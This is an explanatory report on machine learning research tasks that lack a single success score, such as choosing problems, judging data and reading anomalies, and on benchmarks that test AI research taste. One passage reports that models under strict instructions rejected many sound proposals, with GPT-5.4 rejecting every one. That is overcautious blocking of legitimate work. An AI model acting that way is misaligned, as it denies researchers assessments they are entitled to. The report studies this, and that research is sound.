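# Machine Learning Research Work That No Single Score Can Judge

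## What a success score is, and which research work lacks one

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer writes. The product is a model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers bit by bit until the model's outputs are close to the right ones. Research on models is a repeated cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as changing the order of the training data, then writes the code, trains a model and evaluates it, and the results suggest the next idea. One cycle can take an afternoon with a small model and months with a large one.

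Much of the loop produces numbers. The loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct ones, and training reduces it. A model can reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so researchers also compute the loss on data held back from training, called the validation set. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real bug reports from open-source software, and a model solves an item if its fix passes the project's own tests. Researchers can also use numbers like these to train models directly. In reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers, a model makes many attempts at a maths or programming problem, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely.

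Other work in the loop has no success score. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides the making of a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, working out which ideas to try next). Success scores exist mostly for the engineering work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a finer breakdown. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories, including monitoring training runs and catching problems as they emerge.

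People who forecast the automation of AI research care a good deal about which work has a score. Their main concern is that AI able to do the tasks of AI research might drastically accelerate AI progress, a feedback effect explained in Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Forecasters mostly extend trend lines, and Epoch AI objects that these rely on what is easy to measure, while actual research can mean coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success or failure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also cautions that speed-ups on checkable tasks may not hold elsewhere. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers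 alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Such a system has to do the unscored work too. For now people do most of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents (models that work in a loop with tools) that carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Four conditions

In the rest of this report, a score is a rule that gives a piece of work one number and meets four conditions. This scheme is the report's own, though there are similar ones in the literature.

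1. Researchers fix the rule in advance, before they see the work it will judge.
2. The number needs no expert verdict. A program, or any careful person who follows the rule, arrives at the same figure.
3. The number comes in time: soon enough, and cheaply enough, to guide the next step.
4. The number tracks quality, so that work with a higher figure really is better work.

Work with such a rule is scored, and the rest is unscored. Failing any one of the four conditions is enough to make work unscored, so the term covers some rather different situations.

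The rule for a success score must be fixed in advance, which is impossible when nobody yet knows what to measure. For example, a team might read a new model's outputs and notice that it often switches language halfway through a long answer. The share of answers without a switch is then a good measure, since a short script can compute it in a minute and everyone agrees that higher is better. But it could not have guided the training that produced the fault, because nobody had thought to check for language switching.

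Suppose five specialists grade research proposals from 1 to 10, using a rubric they agreed on last month, and return the grades the same afternoon. These grades may track quality very well, but they fall short in a different way, because they are still the specialists' own judgments, which the rubric only organizes. The panel also can't grade a million proposals overnight, which is the kind of volume reinforcement learning requires.

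A success score can arrive too late to guide the work. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Similarly, some changes to a machine learning model's design improve results only in a full-size training run. The scoring rule is clear and a machine computes the score, but by then the team has made hundreds of other decisions without it.

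Lines of code are an example of a number that meets every condition except the last. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality. Those engineers were not being paid by the line. When people do optimise hard for a measure, it tends to become an even worse guide to what it was meant to track, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

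Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check correlates tightly with quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), lists three: the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable by some automated process. Both lists are about training, where a check has to run an enormous number of times. A researcher deciding what to do next week can wait two days for a score, so the timing condition here is looser than Wei's few seconds. Ranking by degree also matters less here. A pass or a fail is still a score, though a coarse one, and Wei notes that averaging many of them gives a graded score.

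Neither list includes fixing the rule in advance as a separate point. People who build training environments can take it for granted, because a checker has to be written before it can run. In research, fixing the rule is often the step where work stalls. In its summary of the debate, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as harder to apply where success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm", and gives choosing a new research direction as the example. These are separate problems, since faster computers would help with slow confirmation but not with defining the goal.

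### Hard work and subjective work can both have scores

Difficult work can still have a success score. Mathematicians may spend decades trying to prove a theorem, yet a proof-checking program can accept or reject a finished formal proof without human judgment. Wei calls this gap between solving and checking the asymmetry of verification. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, where a better packing is hard to find but trivial to measure.

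Fairly open-ended research can also have a success score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an unsolved question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in around a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. More relevant here, people did the unscored work of choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric before the agents started.

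Plenty of unscored work, on the other hand, is quick. An experienced researcher can look at two strange plots and say in ten seconds which one is worth spending the afternoon on, but no number measures whether that choice was right.

Subjective judgments can also produce a score. People may disagree about which of two chatbot answers reads better, but if 1,000 people compare them and 620 prefer the first (an invented figure), the first has a win rate of 62%. That number meets all four conditions as long as "better" means "what users prefer". It no longer does when preference is used to measure something else, such as whether the answer is true. Researchers have also calculated win rates for research decisions. Anthropic had a model judge whether a person or an AI had suggested the better next step in a research session, but the model could see how the session turned out, which someone choosing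 the next step can't.

### Four cases

Few research tasks have as clear a success score as speeding up a training script. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, used a similar task to compare people working with different AI models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to cut the runtime of a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight,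 so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Calculating that ratio required a score, because it compares how long each group took to reach the same result.

Even a speed-up score measures less than it seems to. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The score also doesn't measure whether the script was worth the effort.

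Choosing between two data mixtures is less clear-cut. Suppose one has more web text and the other more code. (The figures in this case and the next two are invented.) A team trains a small model on each, at $500 a run, and gets validation losses of 3.12 for the web mixture and 3.10 for the code mixture, where lower is better. Repeat runs differ by less than 0.01, so the gap is probably real. The rule was set beforehand, a machine calculated the losses, and the answer came overnight. But the losses may not track quality, for two reasons. If most of the validation set is code, it favors the code mixture. The ranking may also reverse for larger models. At $5 million a run, the web mixture might have the lower loss, 2.01 to 2.04.

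The team could train both full-size models to find out, but then the number would come too late. The same question therefore fails a different condition depending on which number the team picks. Medium-sized runs at, say, $50,000 each are a compromise, since they are somewhat more reliable than small runs but cost more and take longer. The choice of a data mixture has a score to the extent that small runs predict large ones, and people on the team have to judge how well they do.

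Research into whether a benchmark measures reasoning, a question of construct validity, has no success score that can be computed without expert judgement. Suppose a model gets 84% on a set of mathematical word problems, then 71% when someone rewrites them with new names and quantities. One researcher concludes that the model had memorised part of the set. Another replies that the new quantities make the arithmetic harder, and that people would lose some points too. They can test both explanations and narrow the dispute, but deciding whether the benchmark measures reasoning still requires a view of what reasoning is. Comparing the scores with those from other reasoning benchmarks doesn't settle the question, because someone would also have to judge whether those benchmarks measure reasoning. This is a problem for other research too, since so much of it is scored on benchmarks.

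Finally, a researcher may have to decide what to do about an odd loss curve. Suppose a run has gone smoothly for 40,000 steps, and then the loss jumps from 2.3 to 2.9 and settles back within 500 steps. The researcher can ignore it, rewind and skip that stretch of data, or spend a week looking for the cause, which may be a corrupt file, a failing machine, or something about training that nobody knew. By contrast, Anthropic's report describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix in about two hours. That work was hard, but everyone knew that success meant the jobs stopped crashing. With the odd loss curve, nobody knows yet whether there is a fault, so nobody can write a rule for judging success in advance.

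### The next model as the final score

Whether a company's next model is better is nearly useless as guidance for any particular choice of problem, dataset or benchmark. It could still be considered an eventual score for all of this work, and over enough years it probably does weed out organisations with bad judgment.

This difficulty is called credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each step in a sequence helped or hurt the final outcome. Riddle's (1999) lecture notes give the example of checkers, where a player can make the best possible early moves and still lose through poor ones later. A research organisation faces a similar problem when it makes many decisions and sees only one result.

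Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 choices go into a new model, and that each one raises or lowers its final score by 0.05 points, with good and bad choices equally likely and independent of one another. The final score then varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √5,000, or about 3.5 points. Getting one particular choice right instead of wrong moves the score by 0.1 points. To detect that difference at two standard errors, the company would have to train about 10,000 models with the good choice and another 10,000 with the bad one, while varying all the other choices at random. The same 20,000 models would settle all 5,000 choices together, but a company may train only one or two such models a year.

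An ablation takes less compute: researchers change one ingredient, keep the rest fixed and train again. They do this constantly at small scale, and it works. But each run tests only one change, and researchers must first choose which of the 5,000 ingredients to test, which is another choice without a score.

A checkers program avoids much of the difficulty because it can play again millions of times, which is what Karpathy means by "resettable." Nobody can rerun the past year with a different research agenda to see what the other options would have brought. If a team with ten candidate problems and enough people for one picks a problem and the next model gains 5 points, the team will call that a success. It can't tell whether one of the other nine would have brought 15, and some of the 5 points may be due to a bigger computer.

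A single number may also not capture whether the new model is better. If it gains six points on programming and loses two on writing, someone has to decide how much each is worth, so the final score depends on expert judgment too.

### Research taste

Where there is no score, researchers rely on judgment, and skill at this is usually called research taste. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, defines it as the intuition and judgment that guide a researcher in open-ended decisions where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. This nearly defines skill at unscored work. Other studies define the scope of taste differently. Here the term is used broadly, to mean skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing conclusions from results.

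*TastyBench* divides research taste into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is about what to pursue, and it includes choosing a problem and noticing that an anomaly deserves investigation. Tactical taste is about how to pursue it, and it includes designing experiments that tell hypotheses apart and interpreting ambiguous results. Classing anomalies as strategic is debatable, because spending ten minutes checking a strange curve looks tactical and becomes strategic only if the curve turns into next year's project. The time it takes a researcher to learn whether a choice was good separates the two kinds more reliably. Someone who designs two experiments a week may learn within days whether each gave a clear answer, and so gets about a hundred lessons a year. Someone who takes on a new problem every eighteen months gets perhaps twenty in a career, and most of those are hard to interpret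 because luck affected the outcome. People therefore probably learn strategic taste more slowly than tactical taste.

Taste in choosing experiments is valuable because computing power limits how many anyone can run. If a team has enough computing power for 100 runs and learns something from 5 of them, a colleague whose choices raise that number to 10 helps as much as doubling the computing power. *TastyBench* makes the same general argument. It cites the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* for the claim that without better choices of experiments, hardware limits and waiting times would soon cause sharply diminishing returns in automated research.

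Five activities account for most of the unscored work in machine learning research. Nearly all fail more than one condition, so the table lists the one that causes the most trouble for each. Some of these choices are debatable.

| Activity | Nearest number to hand | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Citations, or gains in later models | Comes in time: the number arrives months or years after the choice, and never for the problems that nobody took up |
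| Choosing experiments and measurements | The result of the experiment | Tracks quality: a better result does not make it the better experiment, since a failed run can settle more than a successful one |
| Designing benchmarks | Models' scores on the benchmark | Needs no expert verdict: people who understand the ability have to judge whether the tasks measure it |
| Judging data | Validation loss of small models trained on it | Tracks quality in small runs, because the order can change with size; comes in time in full-size runs |
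| Interpreting anomalies | None until someone has a hypothesis | Fixed in advance: nobody can write the rule before knowing what the question is |

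## Choosing which problems to work on

People choosing a research problem have to weigh several things that can't be measured in the same unit. Importance is how much a solution would be worth, and tractability is the chance that this particular team finds one. The team also has to consider the money it would spend on salaries and computing power, and the other projects it would give up. What other teams are working on matters too, because a team that solves a problem two months before its rivals has only brought the solution forward by two months.

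Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. The memory project looks for a way to cut the memory that a model needs for long documents. The team has a 60% chance of success, which would save the field $1 million a month, but rivals would get there two months later anyway. The labelling project looks for a way to spot mislabelled training data. The team has only a 15% chance of success, which would save $0.5 million a month, but nobody else is likely to manage it for two years. The expected gain is 0.60 × 2 × $1 million, or $1.2 million, for the memory project, and 0.15 × 24 × $0.5 million, or $1.8 million, for the labelling project, so the team should choose the labelling project. But if its true chance of success on that project is 8% instead of 15%, the expected gain drops to $0.96 million, and the memory project is the better choice.

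Nobody can tell an 8% chance of success from a 15% chance just by thinking about it. Using results to tell them apart would take about a hundred comparable projects, and a career has room for only twenty or so. The outcome of the chosen project doesn't help much either. If the team picks the labelling project and fails, that doesn't show the choice was wrong, because failure was the most likely outcome even if it was right. The team may need a year or two to find out that the project has failed, and it never learns how it would have done on the memory project.

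Anyone who wants to test this skill, in people or in AI models, therefore needs a stand-in for the right answer. Researchers have used expert preferences, the papers a field later publishes, and citations. Some tests leave out problem choice. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), for example, counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste but measures only what happens after someone has chosen the problem.

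### What experts prefer

The most direct approach is to ask experienced researchers which project they would rather see done. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of research proposals, and for each pair a model has to pick the one that an experienced safety researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which funds four-month projects. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. One such question was what research would help when a defence scores well on benchmarks but fails against new attacks. The team discarded vague questions, added some of its own and ended up with 45. Claude then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic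 selection cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words each.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (something a full-time researcher might propose). They also rated their confidence in their judgments as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Because the two pairs never spoke to each other, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

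| Judgments included | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |
| Final benchmark, mostly pairs answering different questions | 77% | 85 |

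At first, the experts agreed about as often as they would have by chance, which is 50% of the time. Discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose clearly above chance only where a researcher still felt strongly confident after the discussion, which was in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. In the rest, one expert's preference was no use for predicting another's.

Requiring a two-point gap between the scores raised agreement further but left very few pairs, so Baig and colleagues also paired proposals that answered different questions. Often no second researcher had read both proposals in such a pair, so the team drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and checked which proposal scored higher. There were 166 pairs in all, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Capping each proposal at ten appearances left 92 pairs, 74 of them across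 different questions, and the drawn scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. That figure depends somewhat on which pairs the cap removes. When the team removed pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

Each pair's label comes from one person, and a single researcher supplied about 40% of them. Other researchers checked the labels, but a model's score still depends a good deal on how well it predicts that researcher's taste.

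Of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. The others were statistically hard to tell from chance. Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. But Baig and colleagues report error bars of roughly ±10 points, so even the best score is only narrowly above guessing, and comparisons among the other models are almost meaningless.

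Fable 5's overall score of 60% combines two very different results. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right, which is far worse than guessing. The model probably judged the wrong thing. The instructions asked both researchers and models to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but Baig and colleagues found that the question drove 42% of the models' stated reasons on same-question pairs, against 5% on the others. When the team hid the question, models gained 17 points on the same-question pairs, so part of the shortfall came from failing to follow instructions. On the other 74 pairs, the gap between 69% and the human figure is small enough to be noise, although selecting this subset after seeing the results favours the model.

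Readers complained that neither the researchers nor the models had a proper chance. The researchers had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal, which is very little for deciding how someone should spend four months. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) on average and couldn't search the web. They also had no discussion stage, so models working alone were compared with researchers who had talked to a colleague.

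More reading time would probably help the researchers with some of their disagreements, such as those caused by misreading a proposal. Recordings of the discussions showed that misreadings, unclear text and unfamiliarity with earlier work caused about a third of the disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. A further 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which more reading wouldn't settle.

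Strong general ability doesn't seem to be enough for this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were at the frontier on general agent benchmarks. Bad luck could explain those scores, given the error bars, but if this judgment improved along with other abilities, models that strong should have stood out from the rest.

Rejecting a hopeless project should be easier than ranking two reasonable ones. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell if a planned experiment could answer its question. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and kept papers whose reviewers had given similar scores for soundness. They then removed the results from these papers to produce 1,099 proposals, 641 from papers that reviewers had rated highly for soundness and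 458 from papers they had rated poorly.

Twelve models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but they also approved 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approvals of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approvals of sound ones fell to 36.2%. The average of the share of sound proposals approved and the share of unsound ones rejected was 59% under the normal instructions and 58% under the strict ones, where guessing gives 50%. The stricter wording therefore made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 had the highest average under the normal instructions, about 70%, but it rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

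These labels are flawed because the ICLR reviewers read complete papers, including the results, while the models saw only the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. By those judgments, the models still wrongly approved 64.8%. The labels therefore probably don't explain the optimism, though only one researcher judged each proposal. A bigger limitation is that even the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are already several releases old.

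In a test from political science, newer models look much stronger at designing a study than at choosing its question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had graders compare models' proposals blind with condensed papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. Nearly all leading models since January 2026 won on design, but most lost on the question. The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so it's unclear what a model should aim for.

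Reviewers disagree about finished work too. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. A repeat in 2021 gave similar results. Those reviewers could read the whole paper, including its experimental results, while people choosing a problem have far less information. There is little reason to expect high agreement at that earlier stage, or to expect a model to match one panel's labels much more often than another panel would.

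### What the field goes on to publish

A published paper is better evidence of a preference than a score from 1 to 5, because somebody spent months on it. There are also thousands of published papers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used these papers to test whether models propose the kind of research that people go on to do.

Zhong and colleagues limited the literature to work available by the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. AI agents searched this literature and wrote over 90,000 proposals across all the experiments, usually in groups of 300 per model and area. The researchers compared the proposals with the 11,566 papers they had collected from the same areas between January and August 2026.

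They made the comparison in two ways. For citations, they measured the overlap between two reference lists, A and B, as the number of works in both lists divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a proposal cites 20 works, a paper cites 30 and they share 10, they overlap on 10 of the 40 distinct works, or 25%. Each proposal's score is its overlap with the closest human paper, and each human paper's score is its overlap with the closest proposal. The citation score is 2PH/(P + H), where P is the proposals' average score and H is the human papers' average score. It is high only if both averages are high, so agents can't do well by writing 300 proposals about one popular topic.

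To compare ideas, a language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether a paper and a proposal agreed on each heading. The idea score is the share of headings in the human papers on which at least one of the five most similar proposals agreed, with rarer kinds of agreement counting for more. Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another to get a human baseline for both scores.

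On average the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level on ideas is itself low, since the 2026 papers scored only 10.5% to 13.9% against each other, depending on the area. The agents' average idea score was therefore something like 2%, compared with roughly 12% for people.

The human papers also had two advantages. The first is that there were thousands of them, and a paper is more likely to have a close match in a larger set. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having two of the models write up to 17 times as many proposals. Matching rose a little and then levelled off well below the human level, so the number of papers explains only a small part of the gap. The second advantage, which is harder to remove, is that people writing in 2026 had read that year's news. A surprising result in February can lead to ten similar papers by June, and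 those papers will match one another but not anything an agent wrote from the 2025 literature.

Knowledge of 2026 didn't help the agents. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have seen some of the papers in training, but they reached about 14% of the human level on ideas, while the two older models reached 26%. Telling agents more about their field also made little difference. Their matching scores were similar whether they got only a description of the area, an assigned topic, a map of which topics were crowded, or access to other agents' proposals.

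There is little evidence that agents can already pick the right problems. They matched human papers far more often on the problem than on the approach, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that their weak point is turning a recognised problem into a concrete plan. But human papers also match one another more often on problems, because an approach is more specific. Among the 2026 papers on machine learning systems, 28% matched on the problem and 4% on the approach. Llama 4 Scout, one of the older models, reached at most 12% and 1.3%, so relative to people it fell about as far short on problems as on approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other model with a published breakdown, matched so rarely in every category that its figures are hard to interpret.

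Zhong and colleagues also had eleven reviewers assess the quality of the proposals. The reviewers read 192 documents, half of them 2026 papers and half AI proposals, without knowing which was which. Each document got two reviews, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The papers averaged 49 for overall rating and the proposals 39. The gap was 4 points for presentation but 20 for expected success, so the reviewers thought the proposals were presented nearly as well but were much less likely to work.

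Judging by those ratings, a higher matching score did not go with better research ideas, at least across these six models, so the score fails the condition of tracking quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the worst overall rating from reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, yet it received the best overall rating, 47, close to that of the human papers. Reviewers even rated it above those papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. Each average covers only 16 proposals, but the difference is large.

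None of the six was a leading company's strongest model either, and several were small and cheap. The 18% therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for the best systems of late 2026.

### What the field cites

Counting publications gives a paper that nobody reads the same credit as one that changes the field. Citations are an obvious way to tell the two apart. *TastyBench*, the early test of taste whose definitions the previous section used, treated citations as the right answer.

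*TastyBench*, by Mahajan and colleagues, started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from the first three months of 2024, all with at least 20 citations. It kept the 38 papers that introduced new training algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gained citations over its first fifteen months. A model then compared the papers two at a time, using short descriptions of their core ideas, and picked the one it predicted would do better. *TastyBench* combined these choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results, and measured how closely this ranking matched the one by citations.

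Three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all did badly, and longer descriptions of the methods hardly helped. Given the full introduction and methods sections, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. But those sections often discuss the results, so this partly tested reading. Nobody measured how well people do at the task, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were worse than a human researcher.

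Mahajan and colleagues themselves call citation velocity a flawed metric. A useful trick in a crowded area collects citations faster than a deeper result in a less active one, and a paper from a well-known laboratory starts with an advantage. The sample also excluded every paper with fewer than 20 citations, so the models had to rank modest successes against bigger ones and were never tested on identifying failures.

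Citations and expert opinion don't agree very well either. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS programme, revisited its papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This matters for problem choice because a strong team is usually choosing among several decent candidates, the range where expert opinion and citations stop agreeing.

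### Would a better judge get a worse score?

All of these tests count disagreement with the field as a mistake. A model with better judgment than the experts would sometimes lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them, so a low score might be a sign of good taste.

A model could match the expert labels in *TASTE* more often than another expert does. Suppose that every pair of proposals has a right answer, that each expert finds it with probability q, and that experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². For that to equal the observed 77%, q has to be about 87%. The labels would then be right about 87% of the time, so a model that was always right would match them at that rate, above the human figure of 77%. On the same assumptions, Fable 5, which matched the labels 60% of the time, was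 right about 64% of the time.

So independent mistakes by experts lower the highest possible score, but they don't make a better judge score below the experts. That happens only if the experts make the same mistakes, which they may well do. The ten researchers in *TASTE* came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and a whole field can overrate a fashionable topic at the same time. Published papers are even more prone to shared mistakes, because people choose problems partly by looking at what others are publishing.

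The blinded review in *IdeaTaste* partly addresses the possibility that agents were seeing opportunities the field had missed. Such opportunities should appear among the proposals that resembled no 2026 paper. Zhong and colleagues had reviewers read 48 of these unmatched proposals. The reviewers gave them an average score of 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper. The gap in expected success relative to human papers was 26 points for unmatched proposals and 15 for matched ones. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities.

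That probably holds for the typical unmatched proposal from these six models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the two gaps. About a third of the widening from 15 to 26 points came from the unmatched human papers scoring higher than the matched ones. The gap in overall rating was 11 points in both groups. Reviewers also guessed that the document was AI-written in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals and 39% of their reviews of human papers, so the review was less blind than intended, and a low opinion of AI ideas may have lowered the proposals' scores.

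A more basic limit is that the reviewers belong to the field whose blind spots are in question. If everyone in 2026 wrongly believed that some method could not work, no one would publish on it, and reviewers would give a proposal to try it a low score for expected success. The result would look the same as the one Zhong and colleagues found. An average over 48 proposals would also hide one excellent idea among 47 poor ones, and that idea may be all that matters when choosing problems.

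Researchers can test ideas by carrying them out and judging the results. Chenglei Si and colleagues did this with ideas about language models. In their 2024 study, reviewers who didn't know the source rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned them ideas from one source or the other to carry out. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the work. When reviewers judged the results, scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas. This erased the model's early advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

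This supports the objection's premise, because it shows that experts judging proposals can make the same mistake. But here the reviewers erred in the model's favour, overrating its ideas, perhaps because a plan can sound original even when the reasons it won't work aren't visible. The model was from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about how good a current model's ideas are in practice.

The same method could test the objection. A team would take pairs on which a strong model and the experts firmly disagree, carry out both proposals, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which proposal each side had preferred. Nobody has done this for the pairs in *TASTE*. At 100 hours a project, carrying out both proposals for 20 pairs would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. *TASTE*'s projects would take longer, since each is planned for two people over four months.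 Reviewers would know what had worked, but they would still have to judge which result was worth more.

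## Choosing and reading experiments once the problem is fixed

A researcher who is given a problem and a way to score the answer still has to pick the next experiment or measurement, and decide whether a run that looks bad after two hours deserves another six. When a new version scores slightly better than the old one, they also have to work out whether their change caused the improvement or it was luck.

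Scores depend partly on luck, because two runs of the same recipe with different seeds (the settings that fix the random numbers training starts from) end with different scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that a new recipe scores 0.015 higher than the old one. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014, so a useless change would look at least this good about one time in seven. If the researcher runs each recipe four times and compares the averages, the standard deviation drops to 0.007 and a gap of 0.015 is fairly convincing, but that takes eight runs instead of two. The problem gets worse when the researcher tries many changes. The best of twenty useless changes, each run once, will typically beat their average by about 0.019, so a researcher who keeps whatever scores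 highest will collect changes that do nothing.

The steps in such a project have no score of their own, even when the final result can have a good one. Suppose a researcher spends the first 4 of 40 hours rerunning the starting recipe to see how much its score varies. This doesn't improve the score, so a rule that rewards improvement gives those hours no credit. But they may be the most useful hours of the project if they later save the researcher from chasing three false gains at five hours each. This is the credit assignment problem again, because the only way to measure the step's value would be to repeat the whole project many times, with and without it.

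Judging a next step takes less work in hindsight. Anthropic took 129 moments just before one of its researchers went off on a detour, and had models suggest a next step from the work up to that point. A judging model that knew how each session had turned out then compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and about five months later Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as a like-for-like comparison, because the researcher was about to go wrong at each of these moments. A wiki summary of the report, *anthropic recursive self improvement*, also gives a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, where the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both figures hold for Mythos Preview, it would beat people at most moments only if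 over two-thirds of their moves were detours.

### Scoring the end result

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn scored only the end result, not single steps. They tried to set up the work so that differences in that result came from how experiments were chosen and read. They mainly had to remove the effect of coding skill, because a bug can make a good idea score worse than a bad one.

They therefore split the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, reads the task, describes an experiment in words, reads the resulting report and decides what to do next. It can search the web and take notes but can't run experiment code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It doesn't know whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

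This only works if the Coder makes no research decisions, so other models screen the messages in both directions. One rejects descriptions that dictate code or leave the Coder to fill in something important. Another checks the Coder's reports for advice and for scores on the test set, the hidden data that determines the final result. The Researcher sees scores only on a separate validation set. It can cancel a run at any time and can ask another model, the Liaison, about the Coder's progress.

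Each attempt has 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time. Only hours when the GPU is busy count towards the 40, so time spent thinking does not. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and has to use the whole budget.

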